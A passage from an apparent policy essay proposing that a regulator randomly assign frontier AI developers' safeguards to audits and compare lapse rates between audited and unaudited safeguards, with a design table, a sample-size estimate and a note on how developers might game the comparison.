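A stronger version can randomize safeguards instead of developers, because there are only about a dozen frontier developers but each has many safeguards. Suppose a regulator lists every safeguard in each developer's framework and randomly picks half of them. In the first year, auditors examine only that half. In the second year, inspectors who don't know which safeguards were audited check all of them on random dates and count the lapses.

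| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who audits | "Independent" auditors | Auditors whom the regulator assigns by lot and pays from a levy |
| What they examine | Management of catastrophic risk | Whether each selected safeguard was running on randomly chosen dates |
| Check on the auditor | None | A second auditor repeats a fifth of the checks, unannounced |
| Comparison | None | Audited and unaudited safeguards at the same developer |
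| Pass mark | None | Significantly fewer lapses among audited safeguards |
| Failure | Nothing would count | No significant difference after 200 checks per group |
| If it fails | Not stated | The regulator redesigns the audits or stops paying for them |

The figure of 200 checks per group comes from the same formula and is the number needed to detect a fall in the lapse rate from 20 to 10 per cent. If lapses are roughly independent, a dozen developers could reach it by each supplying about 17 checks per group.

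The obvious way to game this test is to move staff from the unaudited safeguards to the audited ones. The audits would then appear to work even if the total number of lapses stayed the same. To catch that, inspectors would also have to measure lapses before the first audit and check whether the unaudited half got worse. Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. A regulator who wanted this evidence would have to draw the lots before the first audit, because once auditors have examined every safeguard, there is no unaudited half left to compare.
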